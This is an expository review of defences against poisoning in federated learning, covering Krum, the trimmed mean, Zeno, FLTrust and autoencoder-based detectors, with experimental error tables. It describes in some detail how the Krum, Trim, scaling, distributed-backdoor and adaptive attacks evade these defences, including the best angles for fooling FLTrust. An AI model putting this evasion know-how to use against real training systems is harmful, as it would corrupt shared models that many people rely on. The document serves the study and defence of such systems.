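# Server-side models of client behaviour as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

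## Federated learning, poisoning, and why a server needs a standard of comparison

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which merges the changes into the shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the method for data on mobile devices, such as typed messages and photographs, which are often too private or too bulky to collect in one place. Google has since used it for next-word prediction in its Android keyboard, and WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

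The server never receives the training data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. A malicious client can therefore poison the shared model by sending a harmful update. Since 2018, researchers have developed defences that give the server its own model of what an honest update should look like, which it uses to judge each client.

### One round of training

A model is, for this purpose, a long list of numbers called parameters, written w. At the start of a round the server sends the current global model w to a random selection of clients. Client i starts from w and runs some steps of stochastic gradient descent on its own data, each step adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error on a batch of examples. It ends with a local model w_i and returns the client update:

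g_i = w_i − w

The server then combines the updates by some formula, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to w. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, which they named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg:

g = Σ (n_i / N) · g_i

Here n_i is the number of training examples on client i and N is the total over the participating clients. Clients do a lot of training between messages, which in the original experiments cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with sending one gradient step at a time.

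A single extreme value can move an average by any amount. Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data and the model has one parameter. Four honest clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average to 1.0. The fifth wants the parameter to move by −5, so it sends −29, which brings the average of all five to −5. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves more generally that if the server forms any weighted sum of the updates with non-zero weights, one client that knows the other updates can make the sum equal any vector it chooses. Researchers call such a client Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, whether through fault or malice.

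### Types of attack and how researchers measure them

In data poisoning, a malicious client follows the training procedure on corrupted data, while in model poisoning it crafts the update directly. Model poisoning is the more general threat because an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send it.

Poisoning attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs until the model is useless. A backdoor makes the model give a chosen wrong answer on chosen inputs, typically those carrying a trigger such as a small pattern of pixels, and leaves its other answers intact.

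The following attacks recur in the experiments.

- In label flipping, a form of data poisoning, malicious clients train on relabelled examples; the usual version turns label l into M − l − 1, where M is the number of classes, so that a handwritten 0 becomes a 9.
- The Krum attack and the Trim attack, which Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, are untargeted model poisoning attacks that push the global model as far as the aggregation rule permits against the direction in which it would otherwise move.
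- In the scaling attack, from Bagdasaryan, Shmatikov and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, a client trains on examples that carry the trigger and then multiplies its update by a large factor, so that the backdoor survives averaging.
- The distributed backdoor, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of poisoning, splits the trigger into pieces, gives each malicious client one piece to train on, and uses the whole trigger only once the model is in service.
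- The attack that Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) present in *A Little Is Enough* shifts every parameter by a small amount that stays within the normal spread of honest updates.

The standard measure for untargeted attacks is the testing error rate, the fraction of held-out test examples that the global model gets wrong. On a task with ten equally common classes, a model with an error of 0.90 does no better than random guessing. Backdoor attacks are also measured by the attack success rate, the fraction of triggered inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's chosen label. A defence that tries to identify malicious clients also has a false positive rate, the share of honest clients it flags, and a false negative rate, the share of malicious clients it misses.

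Testing error alone may not reveal a backdoor. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) ran the scaling attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with the coordinate-wise median as the aggregation rule. The testing error was 0.25 with or without the attack, but the backdoor worked on 96% of triggered images.

### Comparing clients with one another

The first defences replaced the average with rules whose output a few extreme values could not shift. Three of these rules are the baselines for almost all later work.

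Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which selects one client's update and discards the rest. Suppose there are n clients, of which at most f are malicious. For each update, the server finds the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it and adds up the squared distances. The update with the lowest total becomes the global update. In the five-client example with f = 1, the server compares each update with its two closest neighbours. Krum selects the value 1.1, whose total is 0.02, while the total for −29 is about 1,782.

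If the server summed each update's distances to all the others, instead of only to its near neighbours, two malicious clients could get one of their updates chosen. One would send a distant vector that shifts the centre of the group, and the other would place its own update at the new centre.

In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean drops the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, where k is at least the number of malicious clients. For the same five numbers, the median is 1.0 and the trimmed mean with k = 1 is about 0.93.

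The proofs for all three rules assume an honest majority. For Krum, the exact condition is 2f + 2 < n, where f of the n clients are malicious. The proofs also assume that honest clients' data are drawn independently from the same distribution. Krum further requires that honest updates vary little around the true gradient (the direction that would reduce the error fastest on the whole population's data). With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, the formula of Blanchard and colleagues requires the typical honest deviation to be less than about one thirty-sixth of the gradient's length. This is a strict requirement for a model with millions of parameters, although clients can reduce the variation by training on larger batches.

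Yin and colleagues showed that even for strongly convex problems, whose error surface has a single lowest point, no method can achieve an error below the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm), where m is the number of clients, n is here the number of examples on each, and α is the fraction of clients that are malicious. The trimmed mean reaches this limit. But the limit leaves out constant factors, and Fang and colleagues pointed out that these can make a large difference to a real model's error.

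Their attacks exploited that room. The Krum attack takes the current global model and moves every parameter by the same amount λ against its expected direction of change. The attacker starts with a large λ and halves it until Krum would select the crafted model. The other malicious clients send near-copies of it. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For the crafted update, 19 of those neighbours are near-copies at almost no distance, so it has to be reasonably close to only 59 of the 80 honest updates.

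The Trim attack works on the median and the trimmed mean. If a parameter would have risen in this round, all 20 malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one. The server trims the 20 lowest values, which are all malicious, and the 20 highest, which are all honest. It then averages the lower three-quarters of the honest values. The median also shifts, to around the 30th of the 80 honest values in ascending order instead of the 40th. If those values follow a normal distribution, the median falls by about a third of a standard deviation and the trimmed mean by about two-fifths. The error is small in one round, but the attacker repeats it every round, and the experiments run for up to 2,500 rounds.

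Fang and colleagues tested the attacks on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. With 20 of 100 clients malicious, the Krum attack raised the error of a neural network trained with Krum from 0.11 to 0.75, even though the attacker saw only the data and models of the clients it controlled. In the later MNIST test by Cao and colleagues, the attacker knew every client's update, and the attack raised Krum's error from 0.10 to 0.90. Label flipping had no effect on Krum in either test.

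Those conditions favour the attacker. Fang and colleagues said that full knowledge of the honest clients has limited applicability in practice, and they found that their attacks worked only once more than roughly 10% to 15% of clients were malicious. They noted that an attacker might reach that share by registering fake devices. The server also could not count on noticing the damage as it happened, because the training error kept falling under attack.

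*A Little Is Enough* made the same point using the statistics of the honest updates. The attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter from the clients it controls, then computes how far it can shift the value while leaving enough honest clients further from the mean. In the paper's worked example, with 24 of 50 clients corrupt, the attacker can shift the value by 1.75 standard deviations. Baruch and colleagues report that with 20% of clients corrupt, the attack cut the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model by 50%.

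Research on these rules has continued, and *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) studies MultiKrum, a variant of Krum. Work on defences that give the server its own model mainly uses the three original rules as baselines to improve on.

### Why differences between honest clients hide attacks

The assumption that honest clients resemble one another is especially doubtful in federated learning. The data on one person's phone reflect how that person uses it, so they do not represent the whole population. McMahan and colleagues listed this property, called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) data, among the defining features of federated learning.

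Most experiments create non-IID data artificially, using a single parameter, q. The experimenter randomly divides the clients into M groups, one for each class. A training example with label l goes to group l with probability q, and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − q)/(M − 1). Within a group, every client is equally likely to receive it. With ten classes, q = 0.1 spreads every label evenly, so the data are IID. At q = 0.5, an image of a 5 goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability 0.056, so about half the images held by clients in group 5 are fives. Fang and colleagues call this parameter p. The method is crude because it varies only the mix of labels, whereas real clients also differ in handwriting, vocabulary or equipment.

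Cao and colleagues' testing error rates on MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, show how the setting affects each rule.

| Aggregation rule | No attack, q = 0.1 | No attack, q = 0.5 | Krum attack, q = 0.1 | Krum attack, q = 0.5 | Trim attack, q = 0.1 | Trim attack, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Krum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
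| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

Without an attack, raising q from 0.1 to 0.5 does not increase any rule's error. Under the Trim attack, the same change raises the median's error from 0.13 to 0.43, which is higher than plain averaging's error under that attack. This comparison makes averaging look better than it is, because the Trim attack targets the other rules and a single client can make an average useless. Krum shows no such trend, because the Krum attack already makes its error very high on IID data.

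The way the Trim attack works suggests why. The attacker shifts the median by some number of places in the ranking of honest values, which moves the parameter further when those values are more spread out. Fang and colleagues cautiously offer a similar explanation, that more varied local models leave "more room for attacks". The problem also occurs with data that has not been divided artificially. When Cao and colleagues used movement signals from the smartphones of 30 people, treating each person as a client, the Trim attack raised the error of the trimmed mean from 0.04 to 0.36.

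An honest client with rare data also sends unusual updates, and a server that compares clients only with one another cannot tell these from an attacker's. A strict threshold excludes the honest client and the information that only it could supply, while a loose one admits attackers who stay within the range of honest updates.

### Where a standard could come from

Cao and colleagues traced these failures to the lack of a "root of trust". As far as the server can tell, any client might be malicious, so it has no reliable standard for judging them. The defences that followed try to supply one by giving the server a model of honest behaviour, and each can be examined by where its knowledge of that behaviour comes from.

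One approach is to train a reference on clean data. The server computes an update from a small trusted dataset, as a client would, and compares the clients' updates with its own. FLTrust is the best-known example. Because the reference comes from separately collected data, it is only as good as the match between those data and the clients' own.

The server can also learn the distribution of normal updates. It trains a model on updates that it assumes come from honest clients, and treats an update as suspicious if the model cannot reproduce it well. This requires someone to vouch for the updates used in training.

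A third group of methods predicts each client's next update from its past updates. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Sagar, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of FLDetector, which flags a client whose updates are inconsistent with the server's predictions over several rounds. These methods don't need a clean dataset, but if a client was malicious from the start, the server bases its predictions on updates the attacker chose.

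Finally, the server can simulate a population of clients, some of them attackers, and train its defence on the simulation. What it learns then depends on how closely the simulated clients resemble the real ones. It can also probe the real clients and examine how they respond, in which case what it learns depends on whether an attacker can recognise a probe and answer it as an honest client would. Whatever the source of the standard, the server also needs client updates to compare with it. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, hides the individual updates and shows the server only their sum.

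## 2018 to 2021: Comparing clients with an update computed from clean data

A server that holds some clean examples can test a client's update by applying it to the current model and measuring whether the model does better on those examples. The first defences of this kind measured the loss, the continuous measure of error that training reduces. Later ones compared the direction of each client's update with that of a reference update computed from the clean examples, which takes less computation. FLTrust works this way, and most later work on clean reference data builds on it.

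### Scoring updates by their effect on the loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, gave every update a score. For updates that the server adds to the model, the formula is:

score(g_i) = loss(w) − loss(w + γ·g_i) − ρ·‖g_i‖²

Here w is the current global model, γ is the step size, ‖g_i‖ is the length of the update and ρ is a small positive constant. The server calculates the loss on a few examples drawn after the updates have arrived, so an attacker cannot tailor an update to them. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers the loss. The last term penalises long updates, because they do more damage if they are harmful. The server then ranks the clients by score, discards the b lowest and averages the rest.

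This ranking does not need an honest majority. Suppose 12 of 20 clients are malicious and the server keeps the eight highest-scoring updates. A malicious update can only displace an honest one by scoring higher, so each of the eight updates kept scores at least as well as the honest update of the same rank. Some malicious updates may get through, but only if they improve the model as much on the server's examples, for their size, as the honest updates they replaced.

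In principle a single honest client is enough. The server does have to choose b, which must be at least the number of malicious clients, and a cautious choice is expensive. Xie and colleagues proved that training brings the average squared gradient down to a floor of at most

2(b − m + 1)(n − m)V / (n − b)²

where n is the number of clients, m is the number of malicious ones and V bounds the variance of honest gradients. With 20 clients, eight of them malicious, the floor is 0.17V if the server sets b to 8 and 1.9V if it sets b to 12.

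The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, and the server scored updates on only four images at a time. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients, Zeno was the only rule that kept training from diverging. The test with eight such clients was mild, since plain averaging also performed well. The reversed gradients were of normal length, so the honest majority outweighed them.

Zeno's treatment of non-IID data does not carry over to federated learning. Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on clients with different data, and it still made progress under label flipping, but they assumed that the server knew the entire training set. This is reasonable if a coordinator hands out portions of its own data to volunteers' computers. A federated server has no such dataset and must get its examples elsewhere, and the proof requires the loss on those examples to equal, on average, the loss on the whole population's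 data.

### Removing clients that worsen the model

Fang and colleagues tried a related check against their own attacks. The server keeps a small validation set, which it uses only for testing. For each client, it computes the new global model with and without that client's update and compares the two models' error rates on this set. It removes the clients whose updates raise the error most, up to the number it assumes to be malicious, and applies Krum, the trimmed mean or the median to the rest. A second version uses the loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes any client that either of the first two would remove.

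They tested the checks on MNIST with a logistic regression model, 100 validation examples and 20 malicious clients out of 100. The table gives the testing error when the attacker used the Krum attack against Krum and the Trim attack against the other two rules.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack, no check | Error check | Loss check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
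| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The loss check stopped the Trim attack completely but left Krum with an error of 0.58. With the error check, the median had a higher error than with no check. Fang and colleagues say such increases occur because the checks remove honest clients. They also warn that the checks slow learning from new data, because the server may mistake clients with such data for attackers.

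The design of the checks suggests further reasons. With 100 validation examples, the error rate can only change in steps of 0.01, and leaving out one client in 100 will often not change it, so the error check has little to rank the clients by. The loss check probably did better because the loss changes continuously. But both checks leave out one client at a time, so neither measures the combined effect of several clients. If the server leaves out one of the near-copies in the Krum attack, Krum can still select another, so each copy appears to have no effect.

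### From the loss to the direction of an update

*Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) addresses asynchronous training, in which the server applies each update as soon as it arrives and so needs a faster test. There is no group of clients to rank, and several updates in a row may come from the same attacker, so the server needs a fixed threshold to judge each update on its own.

They also avoided calculating the loss for every update. For a small step, the change in the loss is approximately the inner product of the step and the gradient. So the server computes one update v from its clean examples, refreshes it every few steps, and uses it to judge all the updates that arrive in between. It first rescales each client's update to the length of v, and then accepts the rescaled update g if:

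γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

The constant ε makes the test more lenient. Since g and v have the same length, the condition depends on the angle between them and can be rewritten as:

cos(g, v) ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

With the values used in the experiments, the right-hand side is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². When v is long, the server rejects almost every update that points more than 90 degrees away from v. As training converges and v gets shorter, the test becomes looser, and once ‖v‖ falls below about 0.31, the server accepts updates in any direction. Each accepted update can also do less damage as v gets shorter, because no accepted update is longer than v.

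In the CIFAR-10 tests, the server held 2,500 images and ten clients held the other 47,500, divided at random. The malicious clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten. With eight clients malicious, Zeno++ trained more slowly but still made progress, while unprotected training failed. Zeno++ also did much better than training on the server's images alone, so the honest clients' updates improved the model beyond what those images could achieve. But the server rejected about half of all honest updates, even though every client's data came from the same distribution.

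Xie and colleagues suggested getting the clean data from a trusted third party, or from a group of trusted clients that add noise to their examples before uploading them. They credited Cao and Lai (2018) with another early method that sets no limit on the number of attackers. They left federated learning to future work.

### How FLTrust weights the clients

Cao and colleagues brought the same two operations, rescaling and comparison of directions, to federated learning. Their method, FLTrust, gives each update a weight instead of accepting or rejecting it. The service provider first collects and labels a small root dataset, with 100 examples by default. Cao and colleagues give the example of Google, which had employees type on its Android keyboard to produce such data. Each round then has five steps.

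1. The server sends the global model w to the clients, and each client i trains it and returns an update g_i.
2. The server trains w on the root dataset in the same way, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The result is the reference update g_0.
3. The server gives each client a trust score, TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0)), where cos(g_i, g_0) = ⟨g_i, g_0⟩ / (‖g_i‖·‖g_0‖).
4. The server rescales every client update to the length of the reference: ḡ_i = (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_i‖)·g_i.
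5. The server takes the weighted average g = Σ TS_i·ḡ_i / Σ TS_i, multiplies it by a learning rate α and adds it to w.

The cosine is 1 for two updates that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. Replacing negative cosines with zero, which Cao and colleagues call clipping, removes any client whose update points away from the reference. Rescaling stops a client from gaining influence by sending a very long update. It also lengthens short updates, which Cao and colleagues reason are more often from honest clients. Unlike Krum, the trimmed mean or Zeno, FLTrust does not require the server to know how many clients are malicious.

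For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the reference update is g_0 = (3, 4), which has length 5. Four clients with equal amounts of data send the following updates.

| Client update | Length | Cosine with g_0 | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 10 | 1 | 1 | (3, 4) |
| (4, −3) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (4, −3) |
| (−30, −40) | 50 | −1 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| (50, 0) | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (5, 0) |

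FedAvg gives (7.5, −8.75), which moves the second parameter the wrong way. FLTrust gives (1·(3, 4) + 0.6·(5, 0)) / 1.6 = (3.75, 2.5), which is 19 degrees away from the reference and slightly shorter.

The attacker who sent (−30, −40) has no effect on this result. The one who sent (50, 0) keeps a trust score of 0.6, which gives it 37.5% of the weight in the average. The server ignores the update (4, −3), though it might well come from an honest client with unusual data. With clean data, the server no longer depends on an honest majority, but an honest client whose data has little in common with the root dataset still loses its influence.

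An attacker who knows the rule can choose the angle of its update. If the cosine with g_0 is c, the update gets weight c, and the part of it at right angles to g_0 has √(1 − c²) times the length of g_0. With the sum of the trust scores held fixed, the sideways push is proportional to

c·√(1 − c²)

An update at a small angle to the reference has a high weight but little sideways movement, while one at nearly 90 degrees has almost no weight. The product of weight and sideways movement is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals 0.5.

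The attackers' scores also increase the sum that the server divides by, so the best angle for the attackers is slightly larger. Suppose there are 100 clients, every honest update has a cosine of 0.5 with the reference, and the sideways parts of the honest updates cancel out. Twenty attackers then do best at about 49 degrees, where they push the global update sideways by 0.19 times the length of g_0. Sixty attackers do best at about 58 degrees and push it by 0.52 times that length.

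### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also present a theorem that the model FLTrust learns stays within a bounded distance of the best possible model, however many clients are malicious. The theorem assumes that the expected loss is strongly convex, which is not true of neural networks in general. It also assumes that each client takes one training step per round, and that the clients' data and the root dataset are independent samples from a single distribution. The theorem therefore does not cover non-IID data, where the older rules were weakest.

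The proof begins by limiting the error in one round. It uses gradients, which the server subtracts from the model, so g and g_0 here point the opposite way from the updates above. With ∇F for the true gradient of the expected loss, Lemma 1 of the proof reads:

‖g − ∇F‖ ≤ 3‖g_0 − ∇F‖ + 2‖∇F‖

If the reference is perfect, g_0 equals ∇F and the first term disappears. The second term still allows g to be 2‖∇F‖ away from the true gradient. That is exactly how far away −∇F is, so the lemma allows a step directly opposite to the correct one. FLTrust would never take that step, because clipping gives zero weight to every update that points away from the reference. The proof loses this information when it replaces the distance between g and g_0 with the length of their sum, which is larger.

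The theorem needs a tighter limit than this. In each round, the proof multiplies its bound on the distance to the best model by the factor

√(1 + α²L² − αμ) + 2αL + 24αΔ

Here α is the learning rate, μ and L are the lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss, and Δ reflects the sampling error of the root dataset. The bound shrinks only if the factor is less than 1. The paper sets α = μ/(2L²). If μ/L is 0.1 and there is no sampling error, the factor is 1.099, so the bound grows about 12,000-fold in 100 rounds.

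No other learning rate meets the condition. Even with Δ = 0, the factor can be below 1 only if 2αL is below 1, so αL must be less than one half. Moving 2αL to the other side and squaring gives a further requirement:

3αL > 4 − μ/L

Since μ is never greater than L, αL would also have to be greater than 1. The contradiction arises because a correct gradient step is only guaranteed to shorten the distance to the best model by a fraction αμ, while Lemma 1 allows an error of up to 2αL times that distance. Cao and colleagues state their limit for the case where the factor is below 1, which never occurs.

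Clipping does secure something, though a different argument is needed to show it. Every client with a positive weight has a positive inner product with g_0, and so the weighted average does too. As a fraction of the reference's length, the part of the global update that lies along g_0 is

a = Σ TS_i² / Σ TS_i

Rescaling also keeps the global update no longer than g_0. If the reference is exact and at least one client has a positive score, a small enough step therefore lowers any smooth loss. This holds for any number of attackers, even if the loss is not convex.

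If the reference g_0 is inexact, the step is certain to lower the loss only when the error in g_0 is less than *a* times the length of g_0. Suppose again that honest updates have a cosine of 0.5 with the reference. Twenty attackers among 100 clients can reduce *a* from 0.5 to no lower than 0.47, and 60 attackers can reduce it to 0.39. The attackers therefore gain little, but the error in the reference has to stay below 40% to 50% of its length. In the MNIST experiments, the server computed each reference from a batch of 32 images. Late in training the true gradient becomes small, and the sampling error may then exceed this limit.

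### The original experiments

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Two were versions of MNIST, one divided among the clients IID (q = 0.1) and the other non-IID (q = 0.5). The others were Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, the smartphone movement data from 30 people, and CH-MNIST (5,000 images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer). The experiments used 30 clients for the movement data, 40 for the tissue images, and 100 for each of the other datasets. In each case, 20% of the clients were malicious. All clients took part in every round, and the attacker knew every client's data and update.

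The table gives the testing error rates.

| Dataset | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FedAvg, Trim attack | FLTrust, Trim attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, q = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| MNIST, q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Smartphone movement | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

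Under every untargeted attack, FLTrust's error was within 0.04 of FedAvg's error with no attack. The scaling attack's backdoor worked on at most 3% of triggered images with FLTrust, whereas on CIFAR-10 it worked on 96% with the trimmed mean and on all of them with FedAvg. The results held when Cao and colleagues varied the number of clients from 50 to 400. Enlarging the root dataset from 100 to 500 examples reduced the error only slightly.

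The clients' updates were essential to FLTrust's accuracy. On MNIST with q = 0.5, a model trained on the 100 root examples alone had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for FLTrust. The root dataset is therefore too small to train an accurate model by itself, but the server can use it to identify which clients are helping.

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust with parts of its rule removed, again on MNIST with q = 0.5. Without clipping, negative cosines became negative weights, so the server reversed updates that pointed away from the reference, including those from honest clients. The error was 0.28 with no attack and at least 0.90 under every attack. Without rescaling, the error was 0.06 to 0.08 under the untargeted attacks but 0.94 under the scaling attack. When the server shortened long updates and left short ones alone, the error was 0.06 throughout, so almost all of the benefit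 of rescaling comes from the shortening.

In another variant, the server included its own reference in the average with a trust score of 1. The error rose from 0.05 to 0.07 with no attack, and to 0.94 under an attack designed for FLTrust. Cao and colleagues say the root dataset is too small to justify so much weight. This may explain the rise to 0.07, but it is not clear why the error should reach 0.94, because adding the reference brings the global update closer to g_0, and a server that follows g_0 alone reaches an error of 0.21.

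The comparison also favours FLTrust because none of the baselines (FedAvg, Krum, the trimmed mean and the median) uses clean data. Cao and colleagues did not run Zeno or the loss check of Fang and colleagues, which they dismissed because of the earlier results. The experiments show that 100 clean examples help a great deal, but not how much of the improvement comes from the way FLTrust uses them.

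Each client also took only one gradient step per round, fewer than is usual in federated learning. With more local steps, honest clients' updates can move further apart before the server compares them with the reference, and the experiments did not measure how this affects the clients' trust scores.

### An attack designed for FLTrust

Cao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on their own method. They used the general approach of Fang and colleagues, with FLTrust's formula as the aggregation rule. The attacker knows g_0 and all the honest updates. It starts from the Trim attack, tries a random change to one malicious update, estimates from the result how the damage varies in that direction, and adjusts the update accordingly. It makes 100 of these adjustments to each malicious update in every round.

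With a representative root dataset, FLTrust's error on all six datasets was the same, to two decimal places, under the adaptive attack as under the Trim attack. Cao and colleagues say that they chose the settings so that the adaptive attack would converge. But their MNIST network has more than 100,000 parameters, and the 100 random directions used in the search cover very little of a space that large. The similar results may therefore reflect a weak search more than a strong defence. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist, and other researchers have since developed their own attacks on FLTrust.

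They also increased the share of malicious clients. On MNIST with q = 0.5, FLTrust withstood the existing attacks with up to 90% of clients malicious. Under the adaptive attack, it matched the error of an unattacked FedAvg with the following shares:

- more than 60% malicious on MNIST with q = 0.1;
- up to 60% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10;
- more than 40% on MNIST with q = 0.5 and on CH-MNIST;
- up to 40% on the smartphone data.

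At one point the paper also gives the 90% figure for the adaptive attack, which is inconsistent with its results for individual datasets. In most cases, even the lower shares are more than the trimmed mean can handle.

### When the root dataset is unrepresentative

In all of these tests, the experimenters took the root examples at random from the clients' clean training data and removed them from the clients. A real service provider cannot do this and has to collect its examples separately.

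Cao and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by taking a growing share of the root dataset, which they call the bias probability, from a single class. With ten classes, a value of 0.1 means no bias. At 0.4, a root dataset of 100 images has about 40 from the favoured class and six or seven from each of the others. At 0.8, those numbers are about 80 and two. The table shows the error under the adaptive attack.

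| Dataset | No bias | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, q = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, q = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Smartphone movement | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

FLTrust still works when the server's clean data is moderately biased, but it fails abruptly at a higher bias. On MNIST with q = 0.5, the error is 0.08 at a bias of 0.4 and 0.13 at 0.6, but 0.90 at 0.8. This is probably because, when the reference update is biased, high scores go mostly to client updates that improve the model on the favoured class. Honest clients that hold other classes then get low scores, and an attacker can get a high score by pushing the model towards the favoured class.

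A provider may not notice that its root dataset is too biased until an attack happens. At a bias of 0.8, the error on MNIST with q = 0.5 is only 0.11 when nobody attacks. At a bias of 0.6, the error on CH-MNIST is 0.13 with no attack, close to the 0.10 of an unbiased root dataset, but 0.89 under the adaptive attack. Good accuracy without an attack is therefore weak evidence that the root dataset is adequate for defence.

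The adaptive attack was not always the most damaging in the biased tests. On MNIST with q = 0.1 and a bias of 0.6, it raised the error to 0.12, while the Krum attack, which Fang and colleagues designed for a different rule, raised it to 0.89. FLTrust may therefore tolerate less bias than the results for the adaptive attack suggest.

These experiments varied only the class proportions. Separately collected data can differ in other ways. For example, a company's employees may type about different subjects from the public, and a hospital's images may come from a different scanner. The root dataset could also contain poisoned examples if the provider gathers it from the internet or an insider tampers with it. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may not withstand this, and they recommend that the provider produce the data itself. This is feasible for 100 handwritten digits but harder when labelling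 needs an expert or the relevant data are private. Several later methods try to correct the root dataset or do without one.

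## 2019 to 2026: Learning what normal updates look like

FLTrust compares every client's update with a single reference update, so an honest client whose data differs from the root dataset can lose influence. Other defences give the server a statistical model of many honest updates, which can capture some of the variation between them. The earliest of these used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

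### How an autoencoder detects unusual updates

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an input x into a shorter list of numbers, the code, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation x̂ of the input. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error:

Err(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²

Because the code is shorter than the input, the network cannot copy everything and has to rely on patterns in its training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, and in honest updates the second always changes by twice as much as the first, as in (1, 2), (3, 6) and (4, 8). One number, the change in the first parameter, is then enough to rebuild any honest update exactly.

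Now a client sends (4, 2). Each value is within the honest range, but the pair is not on the line. A linear autoencoder, the simplest kind, rebuilds it as the nearest point on the line, (1.6, 3.2), with a squared error of 7.2. The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so they do not detect the mismatch.

In the same example, an attacker can send (1, 2) without causing any reconstruction error, even if the honest clients in this round all send about (3, 6). The autoencoder also perfectly rebuilds (−3, −6), the exact reverse of an honest update. A non-linear network trained on honest examples would probably rebuild the reversed update badly, but its training does not guarantee this. An update with a small reconstruction error resembles the training examples but may still harm the model.

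### Training the detector on public data

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, trained an autoencoder on updates that the server had collected before detection began. To save computation, they gave it only 3,000 values from one layer of each update. They then reduced the weight of clients with high errors. Client k, with n_k training examples, gets a weight proportional to

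n_k / A_k², where A_k = (1 + Err_k) / (1 + smallest error in the round)

If the smallest error is 0, a client with an error of 9 keeps a hundredth of its normal weight. But if the smallest error is 0.01, a client with five times that error loses only about 7% of its weight, so the rule has little effect when all the errors are small.

In a second version, the server removed every client whose score was above the average. Both versions were tested on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters from 3,500 people, with each writer treated as a client. When 30% of the clients in each round were abnormal, the second version produced a model almost as accurate as the one FedAvg produced without attackers. However, the paper does not explain how the server would know that the earlier updates used to train the autoencoder were honest.

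The same researchers dealt with this problem the following year by producing the training examples on the server. Their method, described in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), has five steps.

1. The server trains a model of the same design as the global model on a public dataset, and saves the model's weights after every training step.
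2. It takes a random sample of the values in each saved set of weights, which gives a much shorter vector.
3. It trains a variational autoencoder on these vectors. The encoder of this network produces a probability distribution for each input, and the code is a random draw from it. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal one.
4. In each round of federated learning, the server shortens every client's update by sampling and calculates its reconstruction error.
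5. It removes all clients whose error is above the average for that round and combines the rest with FedAvg.

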